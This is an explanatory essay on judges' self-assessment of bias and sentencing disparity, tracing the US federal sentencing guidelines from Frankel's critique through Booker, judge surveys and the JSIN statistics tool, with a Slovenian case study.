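Only one of the 36 judges thought he was worse than most at avoiding racial prejudice. Experienced judges were no more modest than new ones. Judges who did well on a short test of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong rated themselves somewhat lower on avoiding prejudice, but a sample of 36 is too small to support a firm conclusion.

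These shares cannot all be right, because only a quarter of a group can be in its best quarter. Of the 155 magistrate judges who answered, 87 placed themselves in the best quarter, which has room for about 39. Another 12 judges gave no answer. Even if all 12 had terrible records, the best quarter of all 167 judges would have room for only about 42, so about 45 judges were wrong about where they stood, unless many of them had identical records.

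### How most of them could have been right

Most people can be better than average. Suppose that higher courts overturn nine judges in 2 per cent of their appeals and a tenth judge in 30 per cent. The average is 4.8 per cent, and nine of the ten judges beat it. But such a lopsided distribution would not justify the magistrate judges' self-ratings, because the researchers asked them where they ranked, not how they compared with the average.

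Ties are a better defence of the judges' self-ratings. If 60 per cent of the judges in the room had never been overturned, all of them could fairly claim the lowest reversal rate. Reversals of magistrate judges are rare, so there were probably some ties, especially among newer judges. The researchers asked only for the judges' own estimates, which don't show how many ties there were.

High self-ratings could also be correct if the judges who were asked are unusual. Judges who volunteer for interviews or go to conferences may be more conscientious than those who don't, so most of them could be better than the typical judge. This might explain the high ratings of some of Pruss's volunteers. It wouldn't explain those of the magistrate judges, who were asked to compare themselves with the people sitting around them, unless they forgot that this was the comparison.

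Judges may also have had different standards in mind for avoiding racial prejudice. One might think it means ignoring a defendant's neighbourhood, while another might think it means remembering that police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily. Each could be the best of the group by his or her own standard. Reversals are easier to count, but a column in Above the Law (2021), a legal news site, described the reversal rate as an imperfect proxy for quality, even though its writer had gathered appeal results for 877 federal district judges. The rate is an especially poor guide to sentencing, because appeal courts defer so much that a judge could impose very unusual sentences for years and seldom be reversed.

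Either vanity or a lack of information could explain the wrong answers. A judge who has been reversed twice in ten years knows that two is a small number, but probably doesn't know that the judge in the next courtroom has been reversed only once. The researchers had also just reminded everyone that reversals are rare. Seeing colleagues' figures might change the mind of a judge who lacked information, but a vain judge would find a reason to dismiss them.

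Guthrie also describes a survey by the legal scholar Ted Eisenberg, who avoided rankings by asking judges and lawyers about the same conduct. In that survey, 77.6 per cent of the bankruptcy judges said that judges in their district ruled on interim requests for lawyers' fees at the hearing, but only 45.5 per cent of the lawyers agreed. The lawyers may have been wrong, since people waiting to be paid remember delays. The question covered all the bankruptcy judges in a district, so the answers suggest that judges think well of their court, including their colleagues.

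### The bias blind spot

Psychologists call the tendency to see bias in other people's judgment more readily than in one's own the bias blind spot. In *The bias blind spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross found that people rated themselves as less affected by various biases than the average American, their classmates in a seminar and fellow travellers at an airport. In a follow-up, participants who had rated themselves better than average still insisted that their ratings were accurate and objective after reading a description of how bias could have affected those ratings.

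The online guide *Bias blind spot* describes a questionnaire for measuring the blind spot. People read descriptions of 14 biases and rate, from 1 to 7, how much each one affects them and how much it affects the average American. The score for each bias is the second rating minus the first, so someone who answers 3 for herself and 5 for the average American scores 2. Her overall score is the average across all 14.

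Emily Pronin, a Princeton psychologist and first author of the 2002 study, has proposed that people use different evidence to judge bias in themselves and in others. They examine their own intentions and find that they meant to be fair. They cannot see anyone else's intentions, so they look at what the other person did. Suppose a tired judge gives a shoplifter an unusually long sentence. She remembers weighing the offence and the criminal record, and she finds no trace of tiredness among her reasons. A colleague sees only the long sentence. She has examined her reasons honestly, but this is not much use because people are usually unaware of their biases while being influenced by them.

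If Pronin is right, warning judges about bias will do little good, because each will examine their own thinking again and find no bias. Personal experience of prejudice may not help either. In an essay on the website of the National Association of Immigration Judges, one judge recalled that she had expected to be especially good at detecting her own bias because she had been a victim of bias.

But Pronin and her colleagues did not test judges. The closest evidence from judges is the ranking on racial prejudice, and the 36 judges who took part did not have to explain how they reached their answers. They may have examined their own intentions, as Pronin's theory predicts, or given the answer their profession expects.

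Wistrich and Rachlinski (2017), in *Implicit Bias in Judicial Decision Making*, describe an experiment that tested judges' awareness of one bias. Administrative law judges read about a secretary whose employer had fired her after she complained about racist treatment, and they decided how much to award her for mental anguish. All of them read that she had seen a similar case on television in which the plaintiff won damages, but only half were told the amount, $415,300. The figure had no legal relevance, but it raised the median award from $6,250 to $50,000. The researchers then asked a group of appellate judges about the figure. All said it was inadmissible, and 87 per cent said that admitting it in a trial before a judge would have been a harmless error, meaning one that did not affect the result.

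Wistrich and Rachlinski call this a blind spot, but it differs from the one Pronin describes. The appellate judges were predicting how a trial judge would react to an irrelevant number, not comparing themselves with anyone, and they trusted that judge too much. If they had thought their colleagues were more biased than themselves, they should have been more suspicious. The result fits better with judges underestimating bias in general, in their colleagues as well as in themselves.

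Judges' confidence about racial prejudice also has some basis. When Guthrie's team gave judges a written case that openly stated the defendant's race, white judges treated black and white defendants about equally, apparently because they were guarding against bias. In other cases, the researchers flashed words associated with black people on a screen too fast for the judges to notice, and judges whose reaction times showed a strong automatic preference for white people became somewhat harsher. A judge who remembers taking care when race was obvious may conclude that he always does. Even if he does, his colleagues may be just as careful.

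The blind spot would matter most for guidelines and risk tools if it made people worse at taking advice. The LMU textbook *Judgement and Decision Making* cites research by Irene Scopelliti and colleagues in which people with stronger blind spots were more likely to ignore other people's advice. The textbook also notes that some people who consider themselves less biased than their peers may be right. None of these studies tested whether the judges who rate themselves highest are also the ones who disregard guidelines.

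### Slovenian judges confronted with their differences

Slovenia is a good place to see how judges explain disagreement, because its law sets wide sentencing ranges and its judges have neither formal guidelines nor statistics on average sentences. Plesničar (2024), in *The challenges of being imperfect*, reports on workshops with 81 judges and 15 judicial assistants in 2018 and 66 prosecutors in 2021. Participants read short invented cases, chose sentences alone and then in random panels of three, and saw everyone's anonymous answers. In the case that divided them most, an aggravated assault that led to a death, the answers ranged from a six-month conditional sentence, which normally keeps the offender out of prison, to six years in prison.

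A range depends on the two most extreme answers, so it exaggerates the usual disagreement. But the standard deviations, which measure how far answers typically lie from the average, were also large, between 20 and 50 per cent. Participants read versions of each case in which the defendant's gender, ethnicity or social status differed, and these changes made no statistically significant difference. Most of the variation therefore seems to have come from differences between participants and not from a shared prejudice. Plesničar's team also examined 1,473 real cases across 11 types of offence and could not explain much of the variation in those either.

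Judges and prosecutors already believed that some courts were harsher than others, and none of this surprised the participants when they discussed it in general terms. But when they saw their own answers next to their colleagues', they shook their heads and whispered to each other, some argued with raised voices, and one exclaimed, "This cannot be true!" Prosecutors who only heard about the results of the other studies were concerned but took them much less personally.

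Plesničar's team interviewed six judges in 2020, three of whom had attended a workshop. Some thought differences in sentencing were inevitable because a sentence has to fit a particular person, and one argued that sentences should reflect local conditions. Judges and prosecutors also blamed the lack of guidance, unclear changes in the law, and trials that deal with guilt and sentence together, but very few blamed themselves. The explanations they gave all allow a judge to admit that sentencing is inconsistent while still believing that his or her own decisions are objective.

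Several judges had developed what Plesničar calls personal sentencing codes. One started from about four years for a robbery and said that similar cases always came out roughly the same, though they could not describe the method. This consistency is real, but it can hide differences between judges. If one judge gives every robber four years and another gives every robber two, both can review their own records and find nothing arbitrary. Neither needs a blind spot to reach that conclusion, because each knows only their own record well.

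Another judge knew that her sentences were unusual. Higher courts changed most of them, usually making them more severe, and she could recall fewer than ten reductions in 23 years. Asked whether this bothered her, she said no, "because that's how I see things". The American researchers assumed that every judge would want a low reversal rate, but she took a reversal to mean only that another court disagreed.

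Other judges wanted help. One remembered a lump in the throat when passing their first few sentences, and felt the lack of any kind of measuring instrument. Another wished that Slovenia had something like the German system, with set factors to consider for every offence. Many relied heavily on advice from colleagues, and one had built a private database of past cases. Yet the judges strongly opposed mandatory guidelines, which they thought would stop them from fitting sentences to individuals.

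One of the six judges admitted that the prosecutor's recommendation anchored his or her own sentences, an influence that the blind spot should hide. The same judge rarely read case law and would probably not use a sentencing tool, which suggests that judges who recognize their own biases do not necessarily want outside help.

Plesničar explains the judges' attitudes partly as deliberate ignorance, a choice to avoid information that would be painful or inconvenient. That fits the judge who did not read case law, but it is less convincing for the others, who had no way to look up average sentences. The participants had volunteered, and Plesničar thinks they may have been more interested in the subject than most of their colleagues. Judges who did not take part may be less troubled by disparity, or may never have thought about it.

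### Whether a difference is an error

In the judges' defence, Bendor and Segal's account of discretion implies that two sentences can differ without either being wrong. Plesničar accepts this and uses "disparity" only for differences that no legally or morally relevant factor can justify.

Court records also leave out much of what a judge sees, and judges do not all hear the same kinds of case. *The Judge Variable* (2025) reviews a study of asylum decisions in which Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta found huge differences in how often judges granted asylum. Their computer models could predict outcomes largely from the judge's identity and the date of the hearing. But they also found that some groups of claimants were more likely to come before judges with low grant rates, so those judges may have looked harsher than they were. The models did best after the researchers removed judges with moderate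 or inconsistent records. Removing these judges makes the judge's identity look more decisive than it would be for an ordinary claimant, who might well get a moderate judge.

Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, make a more basic objection to comparing judges by their averages. Suppose two judges consider the same 100 asylum applications and each grants 50. They might agree about every applicant or, if they grant opposite halves, about none. If one grants 30 and the other 50, they disagree about at least 20 applicants and possibly as many as 80. A gap between averages shows the least that two judges can disagree, and only if they have considered the same cases. In most courts only one judge decides each case, so nobody observes what a second judge would have done.

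Auerbach and Sobel compared each US immigration judge with randomly chosen colleagues who could have received the same cases, using applications filed between 2007 and 2014. They found limited disparity and substantial potential agreement, whereas earlier researchers had likened the system to roulette. They point out that the records rarely show how strong an applicant's evidence was. A second judge would have seen the same evidence and would often have reacted to it in the same way.

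This is a serious correction to the raw figures, but it depends on assumptions. The comparison is fair only if, among cases with the same recorded facts, the way courts assign cases is unrelated to how the judges would decide them. The estimates of agreement also require an assumption about how judges would respond to evidence missing from the data. Auerbach and Sobel acknowledge that comparing judges with their peers cannot reveal a prejudice they all share. They leave measuring agreement on continuous outcomes, such as sentence length, largely to future work.

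In the Slovenian workshops, one person chose a six-month conditional sentence and another chose six years. Differences in the evidence cannot explain that gap, because everyone worked from the same written description. No judge had seen a remorseful defendant or a convincing witness that the others had missed. Judges might disagree less in court, where they have more information and a careless decision could send someone to prison.

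An offender sentenced to six years has reason to complain if a different judge would have let him go home, even though both sentences might survive an appeal. Neither judge can answer his complaint by showing that she reasoned carefully and treated all her own defendants alike, because the complaint is about the difference between the two judges.

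## The US federal guidelines: judges against a binding rule

Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in New York City, wrote one of the best-known protests against sentencing differences between judges. Time reported that after seven years on the court, he was appalled by the power of sentencers, himself included, "to be arbitrary and discriminatory". His short book *Criminal Sentences: Law Without Order* (1973) described judges' sentencing powers as "almost wholly unchecked" and intolerable in a society that claimed to respect the rule of law. The book led to the federal guidelines, which many of his colleagues resisted for as long as they were binding.

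### From Frankel's book to a binding grid

Frankel objected that the law gave judges wide sentencing ranges without establishing which purposes of punishment mattered most, so each judge filled the gap with personal beliefs. He did not think his colleagues were corrupt or careless. He proposed a permanent commission to study sentencing and write rules for it, and a chart of relevant factors to help judges weigh them. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1986), he explained that a defendant's individual characteristics would still count, but guidelines would set their approximate weights so that these no longer varied with "judicial tastes".

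In 1974 the Federal Judicial Center, the research and training agency of the federal courts, published a study that supported him. Fifty judges from New York, Connecticut and Vermont read the same 20 case files and chose a sentence for each. For one extortionist, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback later reviewed the research on this period and found persuasive evidence that judges' differing sentencing philosophies had been the main source of unwarranted disparity.

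Senator Edward Kennedy took up Frankel's idea, and Congress passed the Sentencing Reform Act in 1984. The Act created the U.S. Sentencing Commission and reserved at least three of its seven voting seats for federal judges. It abolished parole so that the sentence a judge announced would be close to the time the prisoner served. It also required that the top of each sentencing range exceed the bottom by no more than 25 per cent or six months, whichever was greater. That is why the range for an unarmed robber with little or no record is only 33 to 41 months.

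The guidelines took effect in November 1987. A judge could sentence outside the range only for a circumstance "not adequately taken into consideration" by the Commission. The defendant could then appeal a sentence above the range, and the government could appeal one below it. Frankel had written the year before that he did not know whether the reform would work, but he thought it was at worst a considerable improvement on "the chaos of judicial discretion".

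### How judges resisted

Within little more than a year, over 200 federal district judges, who preside over trials and pass sentence, had held the guidelines unconstitutional, while more than a hundred had upheld them. The objectors mainly argued that Congress had handed too much of its power to a commission and had breached the separation of powers by placing that rule-making commission inside the judicial branch. Some also held that a defendant had a right to be sentenced by a judge who was free to consider the whole person.

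The Supreme Court rejected the first two arguments in *Mistretta v. United States* in January 1989, by eight votes to one. Some of the judges behind the earlier rulings were probably protecting their own discretion, but the constitutional arguments were serious. They persuaded Justice Antonin Scalia, who dissented and had no sentencing discretion of his own to protect.

After *Mistretta*, judges who objected had fewer options. J. Lawrence Irving, whom President Reagan had appointed to the federal court in San Diego, resigned in 1990 because he could not accept the sentences he had to impose. In 1993 two senior judges in New York, Jack Weinstein and Whitman Knapp, announced they would take no more drug cases. Senior judges can choose their work, so the two could lawfully refuse, but their colleagues then had to pass the same sentences.

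Other judges seem to have exercised discretion within the rules. Schanzenbach and Tiller, in *Strategic Judging Under the United States Sentencing Guidelines*, distinguish departures, which rest on a legal reason, from findings of fact that change the offence level. Appeal courts scrutinised legal reasons more closely than factual findings. A judge who thought 33 months too long for the unarmed robber could depart openly and defend her reason on appeal, or find that he had accepted responsibility, which lowered the range to 27 to 33 months. Schanzenbach and Tiller found that judges were more likely to use legal departures when the appeal court above them shared their party affiliation. This suggests that some judges chose their method partly by what would survive an appeal, so the departure rate understated how much judges were steering sentences.

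The judges who protested felt strongly and were not typical in every respect. In 1996 the Federal Judicial Center surveyed all district and appeal judges and the chief probation officers. Johnson and Gilbert (1997), in *The U.S. Sentencing Guidelines*, reported no widespread support for a major overhaul, although judges wanted change more than the probation officers did. By then most judges had worked under the guidelines for nine years or had never sentenced without them. The survey is evidence against a general revolt among judges, but only weak evidence that they approved of the guidelines, because a judge can dislike a rule and still prefer it to the upheaval of replacing it.

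### The Feeney Amendment

Congress thought judges were still departing too often. The Feeney Amendment became law in April 2003 as part of the PROTECT Act, which was mainly about crimes against children. It required appeal courts to decide for themselves whether the facts justified a departure, whereas the Supreme Court had told them in 1996 to defer to the sentencing judge. It also directed the Commission to make downward departures substantially rarer. Finally, it replaced the requirement for at least three judges on the Commission with a limit of three, a change Congress reversed in 2008.

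Judges reacted most strongly to the amendment's reporting rules. Courts had to send the Commission their documents for every sentence, and congressional committees could obtain records that identified the judge. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, a conservative who had voted to uphold the guidelines in *Mistretta*, accepted that Congress could properly gather statistics about sentencing, but warned that collecting them judge by judge could look like an attempt to "intimidate individual judges". The Judicial Conference, the policy-making body of the federal courts, called for the amendment's repeal. John Martin, a former chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, left the bench that summer. He wrote in the *New York Times* that the satisfaction of public service had once made up for the lower pay, but had given way to distress at a cruel and rigid sentencing system.

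According to Ulmer and Light (2011), the Commission later found that sentencing practices shifted somewhat after the PROTECT Act and moved back towards their earlier pattern once the guidelines became advisory. Judges were evidently able to comply more closely when Congress tightened the rule, and stopped doing so when they no longer had to.

### What exactly they disliked

The most detailed case against the guidelines is *Fear of Judging* (1998) by Kate Stith, a Yale law professor, and José Cabranes, a federal appeal judge who had sentenced defendants himself. They argued that the guidelines replaced moral judgment with something closer to accounting. In their view, judges who once had to face the defendant and explain why the punishment was just now added up points chosen by a commission that had never met the defendant and had often given no reason for its choices. Wright, a law professor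 who reviewed the book, compared Frankel to Thomas Paine and wrote that many people now thought Frankel's revolution had become a reign of terror.

Stith and Cabranes's complaint about the judge's role differs from the more common complaint that the guidelines were too rigid. The Commission had declared that education, employment and family ties were "not ordinarily relevant" to whether a sentence should fall outside the range. A judge who wanted to give a robber a shorter sentence because he was the only parent of two small children had to show that his situation was extraordinary, which was hard because many robbers have children. Broader exceptions would have addressed the rigidity but not Stith and Cabranes's complaint, because judges would still have been adding and subtracting the Commission's points.

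Many judges were angrier about the severity of sentences, especially in drug cases, and the guidelines were only partly responsible for that. In 1986 Congress had passed mandatory minimum sentences, which a judge generally cannot go below, whatever the guidelines recommend. Five grams of crack cocaine carried a minimum of five years, the same as 500 grams of powder cocaine. The Commission then based its drug guideline on these quantities and minimums. Judges who gave up drug cases were therefore protesting against both Congress's mandatory minimums and the Commission's guidelines.

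The guidelines also moved power to prosecutors, who choose the charges that determine where a defendant lands on the grid. A judge bound to the grid can do little about that choice. If the prosecutor charges the robber who brandished a gun only with robbery, the range is 57 to 71 months. The prosecutor may instead add a separate count of using a gun in a violent crime. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Judiciary Sentencing Information* explains that brandishing then carries at least seven years, which the judge must add to the sentence for the robbery. The gun no longer raises the robbery range, so the total becomes 33 to 41 months plus 84, or 117 to 125 months. The extra count lengthens the sentence for the same conduct by about five years. The prosecutor makes that decision in an office, without giving reasons in public.

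Prosecutors also controlled the most useful exception to the guidelines. A defendant who gave substantial help in convicting someone else could get a sentence below the range, but normally only if the prosecutor asked for it. Stith and Cabranes thought the reformers had moved discretion from judges, who at least exercised it in open court, to prosecutors, who did not. This seems the hardest objection to answer, because the guidelines were meant to ensure that similar conduct was treated alike.

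### Booker: an advisory system by accident

The Supreme Court ended the binding system in *United States v. Booker* (2005) because it violated the right to a jury, not because judges objected to it. The jury had found that Freddie Booker possessed at least 50 grams of crack, which, with his criminal record, gave a range of 210 to 262 months. At sentencing, the judge found it more likely than not that Booker had dealt in another 566 grams and had obstructed justice. Those findings raised the range to 360 months to life, and the judge imposed 30 years. The sentence was more than eight years above the top of the original range because of facts that no jury had considered.

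Five justices held that this violated the Sixth Amendment, since a binding guideline made the judge's findings work like extra elements of the crime. A different group of five chose the remedy, and only Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg belonged to both groups. They struck out the provision that made the guidelines binding, rather than requiring juries to find the facts, so that no finding by the judge would automatically raise the legal maximum. This gave judges more power over sentences, although the complaint had been that they had too much power over facts. Justice Stephen Breyer, who wrote the opinion on the remedy, had served on the first Sentencing Commission.

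In his dissent from the remedy, Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out that Congress had considered an advisory system in 1984 and rejected it out of "a deep suspicion of judges' ability to reduce disparities". An article published by the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' association, quotes this dissent along with Justice Samuel Alito's later worry that judges might give the guidelines "a polite nod" and then proceed as if the 1984 Act did not exist.

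In 2007 the Supreme Court strengthened judges' new freedom by telling appeal courts to defer to reasonable sentences outside the guideline range and allowing judges to depart from the crack guideline because they disagreed with its policy. In *A Slow Motion Lynching?*, Mark Bennett, a federal judge in Iowa who had sentenced more than 4,000 defendants, describes how he used that freedom. He set out his policy disagreements with the drug guidelines and linked federal drug sentencing to mass incarceration.

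Some members of Congress wanted to bind judges again. One proposal was for "topless" guidelines, in which only the bottom of each range would be binding. It relied on the rule at the time that juries had to find facts that raised a maximum sentence, but not facts that raised a minimum. The Judicial Conference opposed the idea in 2006 and warned that the 5–4 precedent behind it might not last. The Supreme Court overruled that precedent in 2013, so Congress would have had to rebuild the system a second time if it had passed the proposal.

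### Three in four preferred the advisory system

In early 2010 the Commission asked federal district judges what they thought of advisory guidelines. Of the 942 judges it wrote to, 639 replied (67.8 per cent). They had sentenced 79 per cent of federal offenders in the previous two fiscal years (116,183 of 146,511, according to beSpacific's *Federal Judges Surveyed on Criminal Sentencing*). Judges with heavy criminal caseloads were therefore somewhat more likely to reply, so the results give more weight to those who used the guidelines most.

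| System that judges thought best | Share |
|---|---|
| Advisory guidelines, as after Booker | 75% |
| Binding guidelines with wider ranges and fewer mandatory minimums | 14% |
| No guidelines | 8% |
| Binding guidelines, as before Booker | 3% |

Only 8 per cent of judges wanted to return to the discretion that Frankel had attacked. Hardly any wanted the binding guidelines of 1987 back, though 14 per cent would have accepted a looser binding system.

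According to ABA Journal's *Federal Judges Surveyed Dislike Mandatory Minimums for Pot, Crack, Child Porn*, a majority of the federal judges surveyed agreed with the guideline ranges for most federal crimes. But 62 per cent thought mandatory minimums were too high in general. For specific offences, 76 per cent thought them too high for crack, 71 per cent for receiving child pornography and 54 per cent for marijuana. Most thought the minimums for producing and distributing child pornography were appropriate. Congress cut the crack penalties a few months after the survey.

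The judges also disliked some of the guidelines' specific rules. The guidelines tell judges to count "relevant conduct", which can include acts for which the defendant was never convicted. A lawyer's digest of the results, *Sentencing Commission Survey of Judges on Sentencing Issues* (2010), reports that 77 per cent would count uncharged conduct if the defendant admitted it in court or it came out at trial. Only 31 per cent would count conduct from a charge that was later dismissed. Three-quarters found the guidelines manual's provisions on departures inadequate.

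The National Law Journal's *Judges Give Thumbs Down to Crack, Pot, Porn Mandatory Minimums* (2010) listed opposition to publishing judge-specific sentencing data among the survey's main findings. This opposition recalls the quarrel over the Feeney Amendment. Although the question presented publication as a way to promote transparency, 53 per cent disagreed. That is a narrow majority, but these judges accepted a commission's recommendations much more readily than a public record of how each of them had responded to those recommendations.

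### Why the same rules became acceptable

The ranges in most boxes of the grid were the same in 2010 as in 2004, so the main difference was their legal force. Before *Booker*, a judge who agreed with nine ranges in ten still had to impose a sentence she thought unjust in the tenth, and that was the one she remembered. After *Booker*, she could sentence outside that range. Her opinion of the guidelines could therefore improve a great deal even though she changed few of her sentences.

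The early figures fit this. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Final Report on the Impact of United States v. Booker* (2006) found that 85.9 per cent of sentences after the ruling were either within the guideline range or below it at the government's request. Judges did not abandon the guidelines once they became advisory, though they later used their discretion more. By 2024 about a third of sentences were variances from the range.

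Habit probably contributed. By 2010, a judge who had sentenced people before November 1987 had been on the bench for more than 22 years. Most of the others were used to starting from the grid when they considered a sentence. An advisory range also protects judges by giving them a defensible starting point, making an appeal less likely to succeed, and letting them share responsibility for a hard decision with the Commission.

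Ulmer and Johnson (2017), in *Organizational Conformity and Punishment*, combined federal judges' survey answers with sentencing records and argued that local influences play a key role in whether courts conform to the guidelines. Church, in *U.S. Sentencing Commission Releases 3rd Quarter Data*, gives recent figures that differ widely by circuit. In the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, 70.9 per cent of sentences were within the guideline range and 21.2 per cent were variances. In the Ninth Circuit, on the west coast, 29 per cent were variances and about as many came from "fast-track" programmes, in which prosecutors offer shorter sentences for quick guilty pleas. Judges across the country imposed variances in almost half of drug cases, the area where they had complained most about severity.

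The survey cannot fully separate judges' dislike of being bound from their dislike of what the rules required, because an advisory system addresses both. A cleaner test would have kept the guidelines binding and lowered the drug ranges. Still, 75 per cent preferred the advisory system and 14 per cent chose the binding alternative, even though that alternative had wider ranges and fewer mandatory minimums. If judges had cared only about severity, more of them should have chosen it.

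Defence lawyers had their own reasons for wanting the guidelines to stay advisory. When the Commission's chair suggested in 2011 that Congress should give the guidelines more weight, federal public defenders objected. *Statement of Henry J. Bemporad* cited a line of Supreme Court rulings that let judges consider personal circumstances the guidelines had discouraged them from considering. Most variances from the guidelines lower the sentence, so judges' freedom usually helped the defenders' clients.

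### Did judges drift apart?

To find out whether a defendant's sentence depended more on the judge after 2005, as Frankel would have asked, researchers look for courthouses that assign cases at random. Over enough cases, two judges in such a courthouse should receive a similar mix of offenders, so a lasting gap between their average sentences probably comes from the judges.

Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, used the same method to estimate the effect of binding guidelines. They estimated that the average sentences of two typical judges differed by 17 per cent, or 4.9 months, just before the guidelines, and by 11 per cent, or 3.9 months, under them between 1988 and 1993. The improvement was real but modest for such an unpopular system. Stith also co-wrote *Fear of Judging*, so the finding went somewhat against her own criticism of the guidelines.

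Scott (2010), in *Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparity After Booker*, studied ten federal judges in Boston. The judge's influence on sentence length doubled after the guidelines became advisory. In cases without a mandatory minimum, the most severe judge's sentences were on average more than two years longer than the most lenient judge's. Some judges, whom Scott calls "business as usual", sentenced below the guideline range about as often as before, while others, whom he calls "free at last", did so three or four times as often. The growth in disparity therefore came partly from judges responding differently to the same freedom. But ten judges in one courthouse cannot represent the whole country, and a single unusual judge can widen the gap between the most severe and the most lenient.

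*Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2014) was the first national analysis of the question. Yang also relied on random assignment, and she also found that disparity between judges had doubled. Before *Booker*, being assigned a judge one standard deviation harsher than average added 2.8 months to a defendant's sentence. After the Supreme Court strengthened judges' freedom in 2007, it added 5.9 months.

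Judges appointed after *Booker* followed the guidelines less closely than those who had worked under the binding system. This supports the idea that the earlier judges followed them partly out of habit, and implies that disparity could keep growing as those judges retire. Yang also found that prosecutors contributed to disparity. They charged mandatory minimums in some eligible cases but not others, apparently depending on which judge would pass sentence. Binding guidelines would not have stopped this, so she warned that reformers who wanted to reduce judges' discretion again might overlook much of the problem.

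The extra three months, compared with an average federal sentence of about four years, may understate how much judges disagree. Auerbach and Sobel showed that averages can hide disagreement among asylum judges. If one judge is harsh on fraud and mild on drugs, and another is the reverse, they can have the same average sentence even though they treat similar defendants very differently.

The Commission's own later report, *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019), compared judges within 30 large cities and found that their sentences had moved further apart in most of those cities after *Booker*. TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, used data up to December 2020 and found that, under the advisory guidelines, judges largely agreed in some courthouses and differed widely in others.

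Another dispute is over whether racial gaps in sentencing grew after *Booker*. In 2006 the U.S. Sentencing Commission found that social characteristics such as race had similar effects on sentence length before and after the ruling. Its *Demographic Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2010) then reported that the gap between black and white men had grown since *Booker*, and people who wanted stronger guidelines used this finding to argue for them. Jeffery Ulmer, Michael Light and John Kramer reanalysed the data and found that the gap in sentence length was about the same as it had been before 2003. They argued that the PROTECT Act years were unusual, so using them as the baseline exaggerates the change. Fischman and Schanzenbach (2012) attributed the later increase mainly to mandatory minimums, which limit judges' discretion.

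This dispute is less settled than the one over differences between judges, where studies using different data agree on the direction. The two disputes are separate, because a prejudice that every judge shares does not create differences between judges.

### Deleting the departures

By the 2020s judges rarely used the manual's own exceptions and increasingly went straight to the statute instead. Since *Booker* they had followed three steps: calculate the range, consider whether the manual allowed a departure, then weigh the factors set by Congress and decide whether to vary. A judge who wanted to shorten a young father's sentence could look for an approved ground at the second step or rely on the statute at the third.

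An amendment effective 1 November 2025 removed the second step. It deleted nearly all departures and the guidance attached to them, but kept the reduction for substantial assistance in another form. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025) explains that courts had come to focus on the statutory factors, which cover a wider range of information about the defendant. The Judicial Conference (2025) revised the form on which judges record their reasons. The subtitle of Ifrah Law's *White-Collar Sentencing Under the Amended Guidelines*, "Fewer Steps, Same Dance", suggests that the defence firm saw little change in practice.

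For most defendants that is probably right, since judges could already vary for any reason the deleted provisions had covered. But the change also shows the Commission adapting to judges. In 1987 it decided which exceptions were legitimate, and judges had to fit their reasons to its list. Nearly four decades later it deleted most of the list because judges had stopped using it.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) continued the simplification by adopting a package of amendments in April 2026, effective 1 November. The package adjusted the figures in the economic crime guidelines for inflation and removed more than two dozen offence characteristics that judges rarely or never applied, some dating from 1987. Another amendment clarifies when a judge may choose probation or a fine instead of prison.

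### JSIN: showing judges what other judges did

The Commission has also begun to offer judges information instead of instructions. Judges had long asked it for statistics on similar cases, and in 2021 it opened an online tool called Judiciary Sentencing Information (JSIN). A judge selects the type of offence and a box in the grid. JSIN shows how often judges stayed within the range for such offenders over the last five fiscal years, how many offenders went to prison, and the average and median prison term. It gives no sentencing figures if fewer than three offenders match, and it does not name any judge or court.

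The Commission says JSIN's averages are not recommendations. It tells judges to consult them only after calculating the guideline range, and it takes no position on how much weight to give them. The averages can still influence judges, and defence lawyers soon objected to how JSIN calculated them.

Suppose ten offenders in one box of the grid committed the same kind of fraud. Four received probation and the others received 6, 8, 10, 12, 12 and 12 months in prison. JSIN's default average leaves out the four on probation and comes to ten months. If they are counted as zero, the average is six. The ten-month figure may be the one a judge wants after deciding on prison, when only the length is left to set, but a judge who is still deciding whether prison is necessary could easily mistake it for the normal sentence.

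Carlton Fields' *Sentencing Commission Data Tool Is Deeply Flawed*, a critique by a defence lawyer, focused on two other choices that push JSIN's averages up. JSIN excludes defendants who received a reduction for helping prosecutors, and their sentences tend to be lower. The lawyer thought this unfair to a defendant who had pleaded guilty and wanted to help but knew nothing useful. JSIN also includes mandatory minimum sentences, which do not show how judges use their discretion because the judges had none.

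Another defence lawyer, John Hanusz, made a similar criticism, arguing that the tool might promote longer sentences. Charles Breyer, a federal judge in San Francisco and the Commission's acting chair at the time, replied in *Column misunderstands limited purpose of sentencing tool* that Hanusz had misunderstood how limited the information was meant to be. The reply fairly describes the Commission's intentions, but it does not address the worry about how a busy judge will read a single number.

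JSIN now addresses part of the criticism. Users can include probation sentences as zero months, although the prison-only average remains the default. They can also separate defendants who face the consecutive minimums for using a gun or for aggravated identity theft. JSIN has no similar filter for the mandatory minimums in drug cases, which affect far more defendants, and it still leaves cooperating defendants out of its averages.

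It is harder to establish how many judges use JSIN. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) states that more than 16,000 people used it that year, nearly 5,000 times a month. That is many times the number of federal judges who pass sentence, so most users must be other people, such as lawyers, probation officers and researchers. Even defence lawyers who think the averages are misleading have a reason to look them up before a prosecutor does.

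U.S. Courts' *Judiciary Studies Use of Online Tool in Presentence Reports* (2023) describes a two-year experiment that the Federal Judicial Center began in March 2023. It tests what happens when judges receive JSIN data without having to look for it. The Center randomly assigned districts to two groups. In 31 districts, probation officers included the data in every pre-sentence report. In the control districts they left it out, though judges and lawyers there could still consult the JSIN website. The Center also planned to survey and interview judges, probation officers and lawyers.

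This is a better test than most sentencing reforms get, but it may understate JSIN's effect, because some judges in the control districts will have seen the same figures. It also needs to measure severity as well as disparity. If judges moved towards an average that leaves out probation, their sentences could become both more alike and longer. The Federal Judicial Center's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists the evaluation as still under way.

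## England and Wales: guidelines from a council with a judicial majority

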